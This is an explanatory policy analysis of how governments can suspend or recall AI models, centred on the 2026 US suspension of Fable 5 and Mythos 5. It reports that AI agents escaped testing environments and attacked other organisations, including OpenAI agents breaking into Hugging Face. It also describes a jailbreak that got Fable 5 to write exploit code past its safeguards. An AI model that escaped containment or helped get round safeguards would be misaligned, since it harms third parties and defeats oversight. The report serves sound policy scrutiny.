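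Mayer Brown points to a less arbitrary way to use the same law. Commerce could publish a temporary control describing the abilities that concern it, so every developer would know what makes a model subject to the control. This would take longer than sending a letter, but it would treat companies with equally capable models alike.

### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The EU has powers written specifically for AI models. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In July the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, but it did not change the start date for these powers.

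Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask a developer to meet its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A restriction might remove one version or function from the EU market. In EU product law, a withdrawal ends further supply, while a recall also aims to take back or disable products customers already have.

The Commission's text of *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a developer that doesn't comply with a request. A company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.5 billion.

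Article 93 is less clear about how much evidence a recall requires. The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk across the EU. The article doesn't repeat this condition for withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". The first developer to fight a recall will probably argue that the stricter condition should apply to recalls too.

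#### The normal route and the emergency route

The Commission would normally start by asking for information and then evaluate the model. Its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), give it better access than almost any evaluator invited by a developer gets. It can demand access to everything the developer's own employees can reach, including the weights, and can make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators are doing. When it appoints outside experts, it has to consider any contracts they had with the developer in at least the past 12 months.

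Next, the Commission can open talks, in which the developer may offer to fix the problem. If the Commission accepts, it can make the developer's promises binding and close the matter. This process would have suited the Fable 5 dispute quite well, since Anthropic ended it by training a new classifier and making commitments to the government.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before opening any formal proceedings. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They set no minimum waiting period for such an order.

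The emergency route requires a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that a first look at the evidence suggests the developer broke the Act. This could be a serious gap, because a developer might comply fully with the Act and still release a model with a dangerous jailbreak that nobody found in testing. The Commission would then have to argue that missing the jailbreak was itself a failure to manage risk, or use the slower route.

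Developers have far more protection in the EU than Anthropic had in June. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains that they receive the procedural rights in an existing EU regulation on product checks, including a statement of reasons and at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases. Before being fined, a developer can see the documents behind the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to respond to those findings. The EU Court of Justice can review every Commission decision under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*.

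#### What the Commission has done so far

By early December 2026 the Commission had mostly asked questions and hadn't restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety, security and outside evaluation, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and training data. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, writes that supervision had been very cooperative until these requests.

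The European Commission hardened its tone after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should get their houses in order and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall in connection with particular incidents. By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

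In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about several cases in which their agents had escaped testing environments and attacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. The EU was still preparing a formal case more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, while Commerce had issued its order three days after Fable 5's launch.

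A small staff may be part of the reason. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The law is also uncertain. Some lawyers believe the Act doesn't apply to a model that is still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told the Italian press that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The companies could well contest this reading in court, but it is sensible, because an agent that breaks into people's systems does the same harm whether or not it is officially still being tested.

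The Act covers open-weight models. According to guidance reproduced by PPC Land (2025), developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission could order such a developer to stop distributing its weights in the EU, but people there could still download the model from a site outside the EU.

### Privacy orders and national blocks

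Before June 2026, governments that took AI services offline mostly used privacy law or their general powers over the internet.

EU privacy law lets a national regulator limit or ban a company's use of personal data. The regulator only has to show that the company is probably misusing people's data, not that the model is dangerous. A chatbot can't run without processing what its users type, so an order about data can shut down the service. The company can appeal to a national court. If the company has a European headquarters, that country's regulator normally takes the lead, but other regulators can impose urgent measures in their own countries for up to three months.

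To block a service, a ministry or regulator tells internet providers to stop connecting people to it, which requires no cooperation from the developer. The legal grounds for blocking and the right of appeal vary by country.

| Order | Start | Main ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | 30 March 2023 | No legal basis for training on personal data; no age checks | OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored access on 28 April after adding privacy notices, a way to opt out and an age check |
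| Italy, DeepSeek | 30 January 2025 | Inadequate answers about how the company used personal data | The app had already left Italian app stores; the regulator banned the processing of Italians' data |
| South Korea, DeepSeek | 15 February 2025 | Breaches of privacy law, including transfers of data abroad | New downloads stopped until 28 April; existing users kept access |
| Indonesia, Grok | 10 January 2026 | Sexual deepfakes of real people | Indonesia lifted the block on conditions on 1 February |
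| Malaysia, Grok | 11 January 2026 | Sexual deepfakes, including of children | Malaysia lifted the block on 23 January after the company added safeguards |

These orders were mainly about privacy and abusive images, so they are evidence of how orders work but not of whether they reduce cyberattacks. They suggest that a temporary order can get quick changes from a company that wants to return to the market. OpenAI met most of the Italian regulator's demands within a month. But DeepSeek told the same regulator that it didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to it. With a company like that, a regulator has to rely on app stores and internet providers to restrict access.

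Governments sometimes investigate rather than block. The European Commission responded to the Grok images by opening a formal investigation into X, the platform where they appeared, under a different EU law, according to Help Net Security.

The DeepSeek orders also show that privacy law is poorly suited to security risks. DeepSeek had published the weights of its main models, so Italians could still run them on their own computers. Running them this way sent no data to China, which largely solved the privacy problem. But if the model had been good at writing ransomware, a criminal could have used the same copy without any company monitoring its use.

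### What happened to programmers when Italy lost ChatGPT

Italy's order created a natural experiment, because programmers there suddenly lost ChatGPT while those in other European countries kept it. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia, used this in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They collected hourly records of work by more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

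The study compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. As an invented example, suppose Italian output fell from 100 units to 60 after the ban, while output in the comparison countries fell from 100 to 90. The ban's estimated effect would be a fall of 30 units, because the other 10 would probably have happened anyway. This assumes that output in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban, which is more plausible over a few days than over several months.

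Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky also examined daily Google searches and use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. They compared these data with those for a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mix of other countries that had behaved like Italy before the ban. Interest in tools for getting around the block rose significantly in the real Italy. They concluded that people adapted quickly but lost working time in the process.

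Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found a more mixed effect in daily records of more than 36,000 GitHub users, again in Italy and other European countries. After losing ChatGPT, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Perhaps the beginners had been spending a lot of time on bad suggestions. Given the larger sample, the halving of output in the first paper seems a poor guide to how a ban affects programmers in general.

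The finding on evasion matters more for security. The evidence is indirect, because searches and Tor traffic don't measure how many people got back to ChatGPT. Still, if ordinary programmers started looking for a way around the block within days, a criminal group planning an attack would do the same. A national block can only cut the connection between a user and a model that is still running. Switching off a hosted model at its source, as Anthropic did in June, prevents even disguised connections from reaching it.

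None of this shows how much a company would lose if a 2026 model were withdrawn. ChatGPT could suggest lines of code in 2023, but current models finish whole software projects, so a company that depends on one has much more to lose. In *Thought for the week*, Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises companies to plan for models becoming unavailable, though he admits that keeping a backup model ready may be costly and inefficient.

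### Lawsuits

A state can also sue a developer under existing law. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills, so the case concerns the company's internal use of its models as much as anything it sold to the public.

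A lawsuit is the slowest of these tools. Courts can grant emergency orders within days, but a full case may take years, and the model in dispute will be obsolete by then. However, a lawsuit tests the evidence much more rigorously. The state has to prove its claims, OpenAI can answer them in public and appeal, and the court can make the company hand over internal records. Those records might reveal more about what OpenAI knew before the attack than any voluntary report would.

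Lawsuits may be useful mainly as a deterrent. If California wins, every developer will have a financial reason to contain its agents during tests, even without a regulator watching. A court could also hold the developer of an open-weight model liable for publishing it, though the copies would remain in use. Most of this depends on what the court decides is foreseeable, and the case had barely begun by early December.

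### The bills that would let Washington block a model

Several members of Congress want to replace these borrowed powers with one written for AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

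Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would have the government step in earliest, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator is slow or short of staff, the model stays off the market, whereas if the regulator only has the power to block, the model remains available until officials act. Prior approval is also much better suited to open-weight models, since an order that arrives after publication is too late.

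Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. That flexibility is valuable when nobody is sure what the standards should be. But a developer could find it hard to predict what would get its model blocked, which was one of the main complaints about the June order.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would have access similar to METR's at Anthropic, and a regulator could act if they reported a problem. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a description that seems to fit the Hugging Face attack closely. It would let the government require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, while Anthropic released three versions of Mythos in five months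 of 2026.

The three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September. The draft would override state AI laws, give the federal government the power to block unsafe models, and impose a duty of care on AI companies. The industry would get one set of rules instead of many, but states might lose some of their ability to act when the federal government doesn't.

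New legislation would at least answer the objection that the government is stretching old laws. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that American courts would require an act of Congress before an agency could license AI models, because courts expect Congress to decide such important questions. They also consider whether blocking a model would violate freedom of speech. In the 1990s a federal court agreed with Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program, that software could be speech and that requiring a license to export it could therefore be unlawful. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect a model's algorithms but probably not its weights, and they think an approval system with proper procedures would survive a challenge. They worry more that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI.

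Schiff argues that companies can't be left to police themselves, because any company that slows down for safety risks falling behind. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that President Trump has repeatedly rejected new regulation in favour of voluntary commitments. He has called one such agreement "morally binding". Unless he changes his mind or Congress overrides him, the export control letter will remain the federal government's quickest way to stop a model, despite the doubts about whether it is legal.

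## What happened when the United States suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline to comply with the Commerce Department's letter, little more than three days after the model's public release. It stayed offline for nearly 19 days. Some of the vetted organisations that used Mythos 5, the restricted version, regained access sooner.

| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
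| 9 June | Anthropic releases it to the public | Project Glasswing partners receive it |
| 12 June | Offline for everyone by about 10 p.m. Eastern time | Offline for everyone |
| 26 June | Still offline | Commerce clears it for a list of approved organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Returns worldwide | Back for a set of US organisations, while talks continue about the other partners |

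Fable 5 was still unavailable on 18 June, the date some accounts wrongly give for its return. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter that four House members sent to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that day, refers to the model's "continued unavailability". The mistake may come from the length of the controls, which Cyber Security News counts as 18 days.

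### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic and the government's security agencies already disagreed over who should have access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post, one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says Anthropic cut off a telecommunications firm's access soon after the government asked it to. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

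Nobody in government objected to the launch itself. A source close to Anthropic told Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told officials the date several times. However, several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* say officials had made clear that the release would be the first test of the 2 June executive order. The order's testing process did not exist yet.

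Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 within days of its launch and found a way past its safeguards. Accounts differ on why they tested it. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback, while a White House official told Wired that Amazon regularly tests models that run on its systems.

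Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. Then, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call that White House officials had arranged for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

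The administration and Anthropic disagree most about what happened on Friday 12 June. In a post on X, David Sacks wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior White House official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government first called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. Another source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

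These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Even by Anthropic's timeline, more than four hours passed between the first call and the letter, so officials may well have spent hours pleading with the company. Amodei argued on those calls that the finding was narrow and that other models could do the same, which could easily have sounded like a refusal to an official who believed the jailbreak was dangerous. The more important disagreement is whether Anthropic knew enough that afternoon to fix anything, and officials have published nothing to show that it did.

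Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence before any export of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped access for everyone

Americans also lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. A developer may know a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these establishes nationality. Blocking foreign locations wouldn't have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately, so the company had no time to build one, and any mistake could have brought criminal penalties.

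Even a perfect check on direct users would have missed the people who reached the models through another company's software.

The Wall Street Journal reported that when Amodei told Lutnick the order meant the company couldn't offer the model, Lutnick answered, "That's the point." thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes the exchange as confirmation that officials wanted a full shutdown. If the report is accurate, officials used a rule about foreigners because it was the fastest available way to take the model away from everyone. thezvi also suspects that a literal reading of the law would have let Anthropic keep answering requests from servers in the United States, but thinks it would have been reckless to try.

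### What the Amazon researchers found

The Amazon report isn't public. The most detailed description comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. She has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity. By her account, the researchers tried Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source software with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws, and they did several steps of the work by hand.

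Fable 5 identified some of the flaws and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same material to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

This is strong evidence that the answers in the report gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic ran the comparison and chose Moussouris as the reviewer, so neither the comparison nor the review is fully independent. But Amazon and the government both had the report, and neither has publicly pointed out a flaw that only Fable 5 found. More than a hundred security and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, also signed an open letter arguing that other models could do the same work.

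The administration described the jailbreak as far more serious. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business described it as a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the open letter, disputed this in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He said that Fable 5 could not search the whole Linux kernel for security bugs on request, and that Amazon wasn't claiming it could.

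Officials have a better argument than the one they made in public. A safeguard that fails on a harmless task may also fail on a harmful one. thezvi compares this to a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers. The keeper should worry about the cage even though nobody got hurt. thezvi doesn't think the argument applies here, because Fable 5 was built to help programmers repair their software, so no safeguard failed when it did that.

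Anthropic took a middle position in its 30 June account, accepting that the technique got past the safeguards, but only into the safety margin. By that description, the Amazon researchers did find a jailbreak, though a very minor one.

thezvi proposes an experiment that could show whether it was worse than that. Testers would take real software that still had an unrepaired flaw, choosing a flaw that Mythos could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. They would then attack it with Fable 5 and the reported technique, without knowing in advance where the flaw was. If they succeeded, the technique would give attackers Mythos-level help. Such a test would have been much more informative than the known and planted flaws in the Amazon report, but neither Anthropic's account nor the officials' public statements mention one. The evidence therefore favours Anthropic on what the researchers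 actually obtained, and says much less about what a determined attacker could have obtained with more work.

### What the government gave as its reasons, and what it kept secret

Officials never settled on a single public explanation. Lutnick's letter cited the risk from foreign military intelligence, while Sacks pointed to the jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the government would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. That complaint concerns Anthropic's conduct and does not settle how dangerous the model was.

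A fourth reason was concern about Chinese access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed the model. The article doesn't identify the group or explain how officials learned of it, and Anthropic says the White House never raised the subject in their talks about the order. According to thezvi, The Verge later traced the concern to a brief incident some weeks earlier. The suspicion isn't absurd, because unauthorised outsiders had accessed the restricted Mythos preview in April (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). But the claim is still anonymous, and no evidence for it has been published.

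Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the fullest on-the-record statement a month later. He told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, another part of the department, according to S&P Global.

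Kessler's account is hard to reconcile with the rest of the record. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, and the government demanded a shutdown by early Friday afternoon, so there was less than a day for a new evaluation. CAISI might have relied on the government's pre-launch tests, but Anthropic says CAISI thought highly of both the old and the new safeguards. If that is right, the evaluation Kessler mentioned must have depended on something other than the safeguards. CAISI could clarify this by publishing the evaluation.

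The government didn't publish the June order at first, as Just Security noted at the time. The text became public only when Bloomberg obtained it, four days after the order was issued. The Amazon report, any CAISI evaluation behind the order and the evidence of a risk from foreign military intelligence are still not public. The four House members had also asked whether Anthropic received the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order.

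### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Press accounts said officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. The meetings had ended without a deal by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on an agreement that would include a shared method for judging how serious future jailbreaks were.

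Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, cleared Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as crediting Anthropic with "significant progress" and reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Axios added that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

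Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first. This makes sense if officials trusted the users on the list, but it leaves unclear why they had suspended Mythos at all. A jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards gave Mythos users nothing new, because their access already came without the cyber blocks. thezvi argues that even a real jailbreak was no reason to take Mythos away from the defenders in Project Glasswing. The suspension of Mythos is easier to understand as a response to the earlier dispute over the growing list of partners. If that was the reason, officials used one order to deal with two separate problems, and the new classifier solved only the jailbreak.

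On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In a separate post, reported in Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" is striking because the administration had disclaimed any licensing of AI models four weeks earlier.

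Fable 5 returned the next day through Anthropic's own products and was due to follow on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Many Mythos partners had to wait longer. At the end of June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for the wider group of partners, including those abroad.

### What the suspension achieved

The most concrete result was the new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the rest, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. After two weeks of work, a developer should at least manage a high success rate against one known technique. Blocking the demonstration on Fable 5 also does very little to hinder people with bad intentions, because eight other models would write the same one.

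Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It didn't publish a figure, so nobody outside the company can compare the number of harmless requests blocked with the number of harmful ones. Moussouris had predicted that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders, as Kahn (2026) reports in *'Fix this code'*. The additional flags suggest she was right about the effect on defenders, but she was too pessimistic about whether the weakness could be fixed, at least for the exact technique in the report.

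CAISI's tests of the new safeguards could be more valuable than the classifier if the centre published the results. But they were the second round of government testing, and the first took place before launch.

Anthropic's promises to give officials earlier access and faster warnings could matter for longer, as could two other measures it announced at the same time: a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks, and a team to monitor the reporting channels around the clock. Amazon's finding reached the Treasury Secretary before anyone had agreed on what it meant, and a good reporting channel makes a repeat less likely. Anthropic says its new commitments build on nearly two years of cooperation with the government on testing before release.

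The order also gave the government leverage over other companies. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. OpenAI's agreement to delay GPT-5.6 suggests he is right. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on what officials do with the extra time and whether companies respond by telling the government less. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), an anonymous lawyer asked why a developer would cooperate in future if it believed the government's tests were wrong and could still lead to such a drastic step.

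### Did the suspension prevent any attacks?

No public evidence shows that the suspension prevented harm. Officials haven't identified a victim, an attack that used the technique, or a group that was about to use it. The claim about China-linked access comes closest, and it concerns Mythos.

That doesn't prove the number was zero. But an attacker who lost Fable 5 on 12 June could still use GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7 on 13 June. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration that week. The suspension could have prevented an attack only if the attacker needed something that Fable 5 would supply and these other models would not, and nobody has published an example of such a case.

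Anthropic may have better evidence. Under its 30-day retention rule, it still had a record of the model's three days in public when the model went offline. Searching those records for the reported technique would show whether anyone outside the test had used it, and for what. Anthropic does not mention such a search in its account of the episode. If the company did one and found nothing, publishing the result would have strengthened its case considerably.

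### Could Anthropic have made the same repair with the model online?

Anthropic can replace a classifier without changing the model, as it did with the biology classifiers in August while people continued to use Fable 5.

The shutdown prevented anyone from using the technique while Anthropic trained the new classifier. A less disruptive stopgap would have been to widen the safety margin for a few weeks and send anything that resembled the reported requests to Opus 4.8. Because those requests looked like ordinary programming, a crude block would have caught many ordinary programmers. They would still have received answers from Opus 4.8, and people using Fable 5 for anything other than code would have noticed no change.

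The better argument for the shutdown is that it made Anthropic act. On 12 June the company was saying that the finding was harmless and that its safeguards had worked. If it believed this, it had little reason to retrain a classifier and annoy its customers. The order gave it a reason within hours. But a letter giving Anthropic a week to block the technique or face the licence requirement would have applied much of the same pressure. The open letter similarly asked for enforcement with "appropriate time given to remediate" (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

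Anthropic could also have avoided the worst effects of the suspension. thezvi, who thought the government's technical claim was nonsense, still argues that the company should have voluntarily taken Fable 5 down on Friday afternoon while it made its case. A voluntary pause would have left Mythos 5 running for the Glasswing partners, and Anthropic could have ended it without a letter from Lutnick. But it would also have set a precedent that officials can get a model withdrawn by phone without giving evidence, so Anthropic's reluctance is understandable.

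### What the suspension cost

Security teams lost tools they were using to find and fix flaws. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that defenders have dwindling time to strengthen their systems before attackers make full use of frontier AI, and that the suspension reduced that time further.

The open letter's claim that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws is in some tension with its claim that taking them away deprived defenders of the best capabilities. If other models were nearly as good, Fable 5 gave attackers little extra help, but defenders also lost little when the United States suspended it.

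Suspending Mythos 5 harmed security more than suspending Fable 5 did, even though the jailbreak didn't involve Mythos 5. Nobody has counted the repairs that were delayed, but the two models differed in how easily defenders could replace them. Fable 5's classifiers already blocked much of its security work, so for tasks like those in the Amazon report, defenders could switch to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 without losing much. Mythos 5 had no close substitute for writing working exploits, which defenders use to find out which flaws are urgent, and the Project Glasswing partners lost access to it for at least two weeks.

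Allies lost access along with everyone else, and some were angrier than American customers. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British people and companies, according to a report that thezvi quotes. The administration refused, and one official called any exemption "completely illogical". The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. In France, the presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau called the shutdown a wake-up call, and the former prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control, according to Nolan. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory".

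These reactions may be the most lasting harm. Stamos told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States and setting up open-weight models in case of another suspension. To the extent that the order pushed customers toward these alternatives, it reduced the control the government was trying to exercise.

Ordinary customers suffered a real loss, but it is easy to exaggerate. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* quotes the complaint from Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued the government, that each day offline sidelined its engineers and eroded its ability to survive. That seems exaggerated for such a new product. The uncertainty was probably worse than the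 interruption, since Lutnick's first letter gave no end date and customers had no criteria for estimating one. A suspension a year after launch would do far more damage, because more businesses would depend on the model.

### Was export control the right tool?

Export control restricts access by nationality, which is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. Read literally, the order would have let an American ransomware gang keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a Canadian hospital. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls export control a blunt tool because the law was developed for goods that cross a border, whereas a hosted model stays in place and only its outputs are sent abroad.

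R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* makes a different objection, that export controls can only work where there are physical chokepoints, such as warehouses whose contents an inspector can count. That argument holds for software people can copy, but it fits this case badly, because Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint and the order took effect in under five hours. However, the servers couldn't separate one kind of user from another, so Anthropic could comply only by turning the models off for everyone.

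Rozenshtein also points out that strict controls on a model can keep out researchers who might repair it. Anthropic's foreign employees were not cleared to work on Mythos 5 until 26 June, or on Fable 5 until the controls ended. It is not known how much this slowed development of the new classifier. Rozenshtein still finds the legal basis for the controls at least plausible, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky" ground.

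The argument for suspending the models anyway is that no other measure was as fast. On 11 June, Amazon, which had relevant expertise, told officials that Fable 5's safeguards had failed. Its warning was more credible because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and so had a strong reason not to harm the company. Officials couldn't determine within a day how broadly the technique for bypassing the safeguards would work. Waiting risked a successful attack on a bank or a power grid, which couldn't be undone, while a mistaken suspension could be lifted later.

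Suppose, using invented numbers, that each day offline costs users $20 million, and that a serious jailbreak would cause $1 billion of damage for each day the model stayed online, beyond what attackers could do with other models. Suspending the model is then worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak is serious exceeds 2%. An official with Amazon's warning and no time to test it could reasonably have thought the chance was higher.

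Anthropic said on 12 June, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that other public models could find the same flaws. Checking this with GPT-5.5 probably takes an afternoon. Moussouris published her review by 15 June. Once officials had been able to confirm these results themselves, the chance of a serious jailbreak should have dropped a long way, and the case for keeping the models offline should have weakened with it. The need to act fast under uncertainty can justify a suspension of a few days, but 18 days is much harder to justify unless officials knew something they haven't disclosed. An order that expired after 72 hours unless Commerce produced evidence would have kept most of the benefit of speed.

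### The dispute behind the dispute

Anthropic and the administration had been fighting for months before Fable 5 came out. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and the company wanted to rule out their use for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they couldn't agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation it had never before applied to an American business. Anthropic challenged this in court.

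Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export controls, writing that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out of its building, according to Fortune (2026). The choice of Moussouris as reviewer also became political, though her politics have no bearing on whether Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit. Kahn relates that an unnamed source told Axios the White House saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement may have inflamed matters.

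Sacks rejected any link to the Pentagon dispute and said the administration valued Anthropic's abilities. Several facts support him. Officials had approved the earlier list of 111 Mythos partners, they lifted the controls in under three weeks, and they also restrained OpenAI, a company on much better terms with the White House. But the administration left comparable models alone. An official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same threat because none passed the bar that Mythos had set. That is a reasonable ground for treating Mythos 5 differently, but a weaker one for Fable 5, since other models freely gave the same answers that appeared in the Amazon report.

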